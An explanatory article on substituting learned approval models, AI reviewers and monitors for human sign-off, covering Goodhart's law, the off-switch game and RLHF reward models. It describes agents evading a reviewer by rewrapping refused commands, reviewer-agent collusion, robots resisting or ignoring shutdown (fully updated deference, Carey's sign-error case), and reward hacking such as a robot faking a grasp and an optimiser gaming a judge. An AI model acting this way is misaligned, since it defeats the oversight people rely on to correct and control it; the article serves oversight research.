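# Replacing Human Sign-Off with Learned Approval Models or AI Monitors

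## What a human sign-off does and what takes its place

A human sign-off is an authorised person's decision to allow or stop an action or output before it takes effect. Many AI systems depend on one. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer to finish a programming task, requests its user's approval before deleting something, and a doctor approves a prescription that software has drafted. These decisions take time, and their number grows as people hand more work to AI. Developers have therefore begun to give the decision to another model, which either predicts what the person would have said or applies written rules. How well this works depends on what the person's decision was for and on what happens to the substitute once other systems need its approval to act.

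### One deletion and four approvers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same body of code. Local branches are stored on the user's own machine, and remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

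If the command goes to the user, the prompt shows a line of code, and the user has to work out what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, counts 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information for an informed decision. But a user who does read the line knows that the request was about the branches on their own laptop, a fact that appears nowhere in the session. They refuse and say why, and the agent starts again with a better description of the task.

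Developers train an approval model on past human judgments to predict whether a person would approve an action. Given the same command, it returns the probability of approval. If users in the training data nearly always approved branch deletions, that probability is high, regardless of what this user meant.

Developers can create an AI reviewer without training it for the job, by instructing a model to approve or block another AI's actions before they happen. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic says the reviewer would block this branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local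 branches.

An AI monitor reads another AI's activity, often afterwards, and flags what people should look at. If an agent deletes code branches and the monitor runs an hour later, it can't prevent the loss, but it can alert somebody to restore what they can from a colleague's copy and change the rules.

### The jobs a sign-off does

The obvious job of sign-off is to block bad actions. Two rates describe how well an approver does this: the miss rate (false-negative rate), which is the share of bad actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate (false-positive rate), which is the share of harmless actions it blocks. People, approval models and AI reviewers can all block actions, but a monitor that reads finished work can't, although it may prevent the next mistake. Most comparisons between people and their substitutes measure only blocking, because it is easy to count.

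A sign-off also supplies new information about what people want, as when the user said "only my laptop". This is more visible when an agent asks about a whole plan than about a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. An approval model can extrapolate from preferences people have already expressed, and an AI reviewer can identify an ambiguous request and send back a refusal with reasons, but neither can find out which branches the user had in mind. For that, the system needs to escalate, which means passing the case to a person because a model flagged it or was unsure. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

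Human sign-off also provides accountability, because the person who signs can be asked to explain the decision and can face consequences for a careless one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, observe that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable. None of the substitutes can therefore provide this accountability, though a monitor's records may help establish what happened. Responsibility has to rest with whoever installed the automated reviewer or wrote its rules, and an organisation that has not said who that is has lost some accountability even if its miss rate improves. Human sign-off can also be a formality. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access and roll back its actions, because otherwise they can approve but cannot meaningfully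 intervene.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An approver's verdict is a proxy, an easily recorded stand-in for what the user wants, which is hard to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the proxy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

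*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a model with three possible answers to a question. People would find answer A acceptable with probability 0.9, B with 0.6 and C with 0.4. Before any optimisation, the model gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C only 2%. The proxy score is 0.6 times the true acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, on which A rates 0.2, B 0.3 and C 1.0. The scores are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. C is the least acceptable answer and has the highest score, but it is so rare that the score still correlates with true acceptability across the model's ordinary output.

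Now train the model towards the score. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/λ), where a smaller λ means harder optimisation. The λ is a price on drift, which KL divergence measures: how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of its starting model. For new probabilities P and old ones Q it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over the possible answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The formula gives these results at four settings:

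| Optimisation | A | B | C | KL divergence | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.04) | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| Strong (λ = 0.005) | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit (λ → 0) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it moves the model from B to A. With further optimisation, the score keeps rising while acceptability falls below its starting level, so anyone who watches only the score sees steady progress. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A test on new examples exposes overfitting but may not expose over-optimisation, because the model has become better at what the score measures.

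*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. The extremal kind appears when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. It is hard to catch when testing an approver, because mild optimisation gives little warning of it. In the causal kind, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone else manipulates the proxy for their own ends. Only this last kind requires bad intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) states the general finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the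 optimiser intends.

### How pressure reaches an approver

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for whatever the proxy approves. It arises most directly in training, when developers use an approval model's score as the training signal for another model. The approval model is then a reward model, and the trained model shifts towards whatever scores well, as in the table.

Retrying needs no training. When Claude Code's reviewer refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent may try something else. Ideally the agent finds a safer method, such as deleting only local branches, but it could also wrap the refused deletion in a script that the reviewer fails to recognise. If a reviewer misses one bad action in ten and judges three attempts independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Real attempts are not independent. The reviewer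 will usually refuse an identical command again, but its reasons also tell the agent what to avoid.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, describes that problem in his own system. His optimiser had up to three attempts to satisfy a grading model and kept a record of the earlier objections, so a change accepted on the third attempt might be better or might only be better at satisfying the grader. The person who sets a limit may not be able to tell the difference either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another approach, and could not say whether it still respected the boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that OpenAI's coding agent Codex leaves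 approval to a separate agent because training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure for it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The system also halts a session after repeated refusals.

The remaining route is selection, in which somebody tries several systems, prompts or workflows and keeps whichever passes most often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result; Meta had 27 versions under test in one month. Choosing the highest score inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions and independent, normally distributed noise in their scores, the highest score is on average about two standard deviations above the true value.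 The judges on Chatbot Arena were people, so the problem arises even without a model as the judge.

Selection can also reward a simple fault. In Wahi's prototype, an optimiser replaced a code-quality judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned unusable prose, and the software silently recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection step chose the placeholder rubric. A company that keeps the workflow with the fewest refusals is running the same kind of search.

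### Updating an approver

A fixed proxy is one that is no longer updated from human judgment. Refreshing it means collecting new judgments and changing the approver to match them. The most useful judgments are those on the system's current outputs. In the worked example, answer C makes up one in fifty of the starting model's answers but seven in ten under strong optimisation, so people who review the optimised system's answers see it far more often and can mark it down.

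The labels used to train an approval model also have to reflect actual judgment. Records of who clicked "approve" are plentiful, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. A model retrained on such approvals learns to approve what tired or rushed people approve. Using labels from another model doesn't solve this problem. Wahi admits that a model calibrated on human scores supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code directories in his benchmark.

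Developers can update an AI reviewer by rewriting its instructions, but this may not make it more accurate. Wahi revised an AI judge's prompt over several rounds and measured how often the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings. Four rounds of better definitions and stricter rules left agreement at or below the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%.

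### Shared errors, collusion and what people see

A second model helps most when it errs on different cases from the first. If an agent makes a bad move in 10% of tasks and its reviewer misses 10% of bad moves, 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If the reviewer misses half of this agent's bad moves, 5% do. Errors are correlated when two reviewers, or an agent and its reviewer, make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, and finds that this is more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

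Collusion occurs when a reviewer lets bad work through because it and the model it reviews both gain by it, or because they share an aim against the overseer. An agent and a reviewer that both read "old branches" as including the remote ones are making correlated errors, whereas a reviewer that approves the deletion because training rewarded both models for finished tasks is colluding. A reviewer from another developer may help with correlated errors, but addressing collusion calls for changes to what the models gain and how they can communicate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that nothing is flagged when two models agree, so both failures look like success in the log.

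Escalations alone reveal little about an approver's misses, because they bring people the cases a model doubted and not its confident mistakes. In a spot check, people examine a random sample that includes cases the model approved, so they can find such mistakes if the sample is large enough given how rare they are. Where real faults are too rare to measure, an organisation can plant known faults, called seeded errors, to test whether reviewers catch them. Reid and colleagues recommend this for human reviewers as well. Some faults show only in the outcome. Six times, a change that Wahi's grading model had approved made the system measurably worse when he ran it, once cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

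### The case for substitution

The person a model would replace seldom has time to review every request carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a budget. A reviewer can read five requests closely, but after hundreds of routine ones they are primed to click "approve" and will let a malicious action through. That argument rests on modelling, but Anthropic has tested something similar on people. It planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

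Constant prompts also drive people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval was involved in 80 of its 290 reports of file damage. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users permitted every command beginning with "python", which allows nearly anything. An AI reviewer with a known miss rate is better than such blanket approval, and it may leave people enough attention for the few decisions that need it.

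The argument against human sign-off is about blocking and reviewer fatigue, though. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in automated approval, still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Reid and colleagues would send low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and irreversible or unfamiliar ones to a person. They would also reserve some ordinary decisions for people, partly to keep reviewers competent and partly to supply training data.

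Two systems can both advertise AI approval and differ in almost everything that matters, so it helps to put the same questions to each:

- What searches for the approver's weak points? A training run may use its score, an agent may be free to retry, or managers may keep whatever passes most often.
- How do its owners update it, how often, and from whose judgments?
- What do people still see: every case, a random sample, or only what a model flagged?
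- When the approver is wrong, how does anyone find out, and can they still undo the damage?

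## The off-switch game with a model in the human's place

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that can wait for a person's permission or go ahead without it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues devised it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to work out when a machine built to serve someone would let that person stop it. The game measures the value of the information a human sign-off supplies, so it can also show what is lost when a model gives the verdict instead.

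### What waiting is worth

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering one action, whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants the best outcome for the human and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and then the human either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

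Suppose the human allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting then yields max(U, 0), which is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. A robot that decides alone has to act or stop based on E[U], so the most it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

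If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, acting alone yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A perfect approver allows only the good actions, which yields 7. An approver that blocks a share c of the bad actions and a share f of the good ones yields 7(1 − f) − 6(1 − c), so waiting for approval beats acting alone only if 6c is greater than 7f.

| Approver | Value of waiting | Gain over acting alone |
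|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 7.0 | +6.0 |
| Passes all good actions, catches 89% of bad ones | 6.3 | +5.3 |
| Passes all good actions, catches 13.6% of bad ones | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Approves everything | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The 89% and 13.6% are the catch rates of Anthropic's AI reviewer and its human testers. Those rates go into the formula with the generous assumption that neither the reviewer nor the testers blocked anything harmless.

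The gain from asking shrinks as the robot grows more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If the booking's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. The game assumes that interrupting the user does no harm. If the interruption reduced the value of asking by more than 0.5, the more confident assistant would be right to book without asking.

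### A verdict the robot can predict

Suppose a model gives the verdict instead, and let M = 1 if it approves the action and M = 0 if it refuses. If M follows from what the robot already knows, it is a constant under the robot's beliefs, so E[U·M] = M·E[U]. This equals either E[U] or 0, and neither is greater than max(E[U], 0), so the robot gains nothing by waiting for the model. In the example, waiting yields 1 if the model approves and 0 if it refuses, but the robot could get 1 by acting alone.

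A verdict that is random noise gives the system no reason to wait for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human whose choice has nothing to do with U. If such a human approves with probability p, waiting is worth p·E[U], which again is never more than the larger of E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of stopping. A person who clicks "approve" on everything has p = 1.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. They call one player's observations redundant if they add no information about the state of the world to what the other player has observed. If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal way to play in which the AI never waits for the human's decision. If the AI's observations are redundant, there is one in which it always waits.

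An approval model is not redundant if it holds human judgments that the robot has never seen. Suppose that 20% of all actions are bad in ways people have refused before, and another 10% are bad because of something that changed this week. A model trained on past refusals catches the first group, so waiting for its verdict is worth 7 − 2 = 5, compared with 1 for acting alone. But once the robot learns to predict the model's verdicts, it can drop the actions the model would refuse and carry out the other 80%. Those are worth 6.25 each on average, so the robot gets 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 without asking. The model then adds nothing, while a person who knows about this week's change would still add 2. The model becomes worth consulting again if people judge new cases and its developers retrain it on those judgments.

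A redundant model does no harm if the robot's beliefs are sound, because the robot already takes only actions the model would approve. But people want an approver mainly for when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

### Human error and misplaced certainty

The theorem assumes a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also derive what happens with an approver who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

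σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is its slope, which measures how strongly the verdict depends on the action's value. A correction is a verdict that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections were random. Waiting therefore helps when the robot is unsure and the verdict tracks the action's value closely, which it does less when the person is tired.

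If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing from a perfect approver and loses by waiting for a fallible one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result: when the human's rationality is limited, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty would defer so often that it would be of little use. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a result by Smitha Milli and co-authors that a robot with a good model of an error-prone human can serve that human better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following the literal instruction. This is a reasonable argument for replacing sign-off with a model, but it depends on the model being good.

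Neth questions the theorem's assumptions about the robot. The value of waiting rests on the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent designed to give extra weight to worst cases can rationally refuse information because it might mislead. Even an agent that values information may misinterpret the answer it receives.

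A robot's uncertainty protects the human only against mistakes that the robot's beliefs allow for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can remove that protection. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, the robot's code contains a sign error and it computes 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it prefers the risky action for either value, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This subtracts 2.5 from the expected value of a game whose highest payoff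 is 2. Giving the human a shutdown command makes no difference, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the command.

### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised an objection that applies even to bug-free code. The robot waits because the human's verdict gives it information, but a capable robot could get the same information by watching what people do and reading what they write. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing from the verdict and has no further reason to defer. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that foresees this point may resist being switched off today so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the robot might disable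 the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI might welcome advice about the colour because it is unsure which one to use, but it is certain that it should make paperclips, so a human's objection to them gives it no reason to stop.

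Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that if a robot starts with the true human values among its hypotheses and learns well, it will end up right, and people will have nothing to correct. That seems correct, but it depends entirely on the starting hypotheses, which is where Carey's sign error caused the failure. MIRI's argument concerns very capable machines, but a fixed approval model creates a small version of the problem much sooner, because an agent can learn the model's verdicts from a log of past decisions. It is much harder to learn everything a person will say about new cases, because the person keeps finding things out.

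### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows all the relevant facts. In practice, an agent that has read the code knows things its user does not, and the user knows things that are not in the code. Garber and colleagues show with a small example that such an agent should sometimes act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing.

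A user wants some files deleted. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The AI has obtained deletion code that is equally likely to suit the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
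| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks but cannot say which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Legacy code can do little damage, so asking about it blocks more good deletions than bad ones.

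Giving the user more information can backfire by making the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best policy has the AI ask every time if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but less often if the user knows the full number. The dependable remedy is complete communication. The AI can always ask at no loss if it can tell the user everything it has observed, and it never needs to ask if the user can tell it everything instead. Detailed written rules and approval models are attempts to pass on everything the user knows, and they work to the extent that this knowledge can be written down or learned in advance.

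The AI may also fail to warn the user. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The planned grasp is worth −840 if the bracket fails and +430 if the shelf is sound. The floor operator can't see the sensor readings and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. An operator who goes by that average will approve the grasp even if asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot can predict the answer, so it doesn't ask and the shelf collapses. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the grasp, and their average payoff is 96 higher than if the robot never asked. To avoid the operator's mistake, an approval model needs to treat the request itself as evidence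 of a hazard, rather than score the grasp only by how such grasps usually turn out.

### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2014 for building agents on predicted approval from the start. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states this as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), which is how good the operator would consider *a* "upon reflection".

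One advantage is that Hugh seldom has to rate anything, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Another is that the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that the real one would have to make in seconds, and can have assistants, computers and hindsight. Christiano also expects such agents to fail gently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to hide the error from its owner, whereas an agent that predicts the ratings of an apathetic Hugh would do sloppy work, and Hugh would notice. However, Arthur takes only actions that would look good to Hugh, which limits the quality of his work. At chess, for example, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good.

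The proposal accepts the redundancy that the off-switch game exposes. Arthur acts on his prediction of Hugh's verdict instead of waiting for it. This works if the prediction is accurate and Hugh's ratings carry the right information, but Christiano shows how easily the ratings can fail. In his example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. To prevent this, Hugh has to give risky crossings low ratings or make the penalty reflect the size of the disaster.

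Approval models trained on yes-or-no decisions have the same weakness. In the worked example, a well-informed person would approve the action with probability 0.7. If the bad outcome were worth −200 instead of −20, that probability would still be 0.7, but the action's expected value would fall from 1 to −53. A system that allows any action with a predicted approval above one half would allow it in both cases.

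Christiano was cautious about learning approval from examples alone and would not have done so where the stakes were high. He also recommended that in such settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even when Arthur has predicted the answer correctly. That way, Arthur will also ask when he is confident but wrong. Hugh has to require these consultations because Arthur would judge them wasteful if he reasoned as in the off-switch game.

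### Treating the proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a way for an agent to recognise when its instructions have stopped being reliable. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a function that rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her function literally will cross lava if that is the shortest route. The robot can instead treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants, and consider which true objectives could have led her to write it for the lava-free maps she had in mind.

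The method assumes that Alice is likely to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true objective. For a given true objective, the probability that she chooses a proxy is proportional to exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces there), where β measures how good a designer she is. The method then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true objective from the proxy she wrote. If the training map has no lava, an objective that severely punishes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so both remain credible. The robot draws a sample of credible objectives and picks the route with the best worst-case value across them.

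The researchers tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had no lava sensor and had to work from raw measurements. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robots using the new method faced a harder inference, because Alice's proxy now scored the classifier's labels and was no longer a weighted sum of the raw measurements. An approval model that must sort each request into a familiar category can mistake a new danger for something safe in the same way.

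A robot that always plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected the robot to make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. The off-switch game gives a rule for when to ask. If the agent would otherwise act, the value of checking with a perfect approver is the probability that the action is bad times the loss if it is. Suppose a bad action causes a loss of 20 and an interruption causes a loss of 1. Checking a familiar request with a 2% chance of being bad is worth 0.4, so the agent goes ahead, but checking a novel one with a 30% chance is worth 6, so it asks. If the loss from a bad action is 200, checking the familiar request is worth 4, and the agent should ask about that too.

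The rule is only as reliable as its probabilities, so the agent's owners still need spot checks. Similarly, inverse reward design can't recover an objective that was missing from its hypotheses.

### Gates that do not depend on the agent's wishes

In the off-switch game, the robot chooses whether to wait. Developers can remove this choice by putting the approval step in separate software that holds the action until a verdict arrives, as the permission systems of Claude Code and Codex do. Carey tests this in the version of the game with the sign error. When the shutdown command overrides the robot's decision, the human can order the safe action and then shutdown. A working robot follows the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it but has to obey the second and earns 0. The expected value is 0.9.

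The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the point where the command applies. In one of Carey's variants, a trivial reward for doing so is enough. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, and for a robot that has no incentive to remove it. *The Veto Variable* mentions the philosopher Elliott Thornley's approach to the incentive, which is to build agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such agents would not need to be uncertain about their goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also does without that uncertainty and examines when to use a limited supply of human oversight.

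A gate changes what the redundancy result implies. The average in E[U·M] uses the robot's own beliefs, so the result describes what the robot expects to gain by waiting, and its owner may gain much more. Carey's faulty robot scores the risky action at +54 when it is worth −50 to the human. The robot would expect no benefit from consulting a model that computed the value correctly, but a gate run by that model would spare the human a loss of 50. Similarly, an AI reviewer can stop most dangerous commands without having any facts that the agent lacks, because it reassesses facts the agent has misjudged. If the reviewer makes the same misjudgment, it approves the command.

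## Reward models trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on human judgments when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People compare a limited number of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Developers then use its scores to train another model. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release, and it remains one stage of chatbot training.

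RLHF puts an approval model under far more optimization pressure than a permission prompt does. An agent may retry a few times after a refusal, but a training run can submit millions of outputs to one reward model, and the scores change what the trained model produces next. The finished model then responds to users without anyone approving its answers, so people's control over those answers depends on how well the reward model still matched their judgment when training ended.

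### From choices to scores

Developers usually ask people to compare examples rather than score them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people compare two examples of behaviour more consistently than they score one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and had the same experience with text.

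A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person picks the best. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and answer into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

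Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

At the start of training, the scores are close to random. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. If A's score is one point higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The adjustment is therefore largest where the reward model was confident and wrong.

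The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model can rank answers, but no particular score marks where an answer becomes acceptable, and the better of two unacceptable answers still gets the higher score. Anyone using such a model for sign-off has to set a threshold using other human judgments.

The formula also assumes one score per answer, although people disagree. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the labellers they had hired 46% of the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random in 10% of cases. But if half the labellers strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the reward model learns to score the two equally, as it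 would if everyone found them equally good.

### Training on the score

Researchers call the model in training the policy. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy from drifting too far, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

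Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The policy now gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and the starting model gave it with probability ρ(y|x). If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0 and the answer loses 3λ points. The average penalty over the policy's answers is λ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy for this objective follows the formula from the earlier three-answer example.

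The penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those that people judged, because the reward model may be wrong about anything else. It also keeps the answers varied. In one of Ziegler's tasks, the labellers judged only the style of a text, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026.

Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human judgments for their summarisation models and trained the policy on 2 million of its own summaries, or about 33 summaries for every human judgment.

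### Early successes and failures

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that agents could learn to play Atari games and control simulated robots from a small amount of human feedback. From time to time, a person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which usually took three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. An Atari run needed about $36 of human time at the US minimum wage and $25 of computer time.

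OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects. The robot put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The human evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly learned to predict their approval. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

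Other failures occurred because the reward model had stopped learning. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and its rallies repeated the same moves indefinitely. The early clips showed a clumsy agent, so the comparisons taught the reward model only part of what matters in Pong. Once the agent had mastered that part, the reward model gave it no incentive to improve further. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

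Ziegler and colleagues compared text-generating policies trained with a fixed reward model to policies whose reward model kept receiving new human comparisons. For summaries of online posts, labellers preferred the policy with the updated reward model 71% of the time. The policy with the fixed reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, people liked the two versions about equally. A fixed reward model may therefore be good enough where the task is easy to learn from a few thousand examples and the policy does not have to change much.

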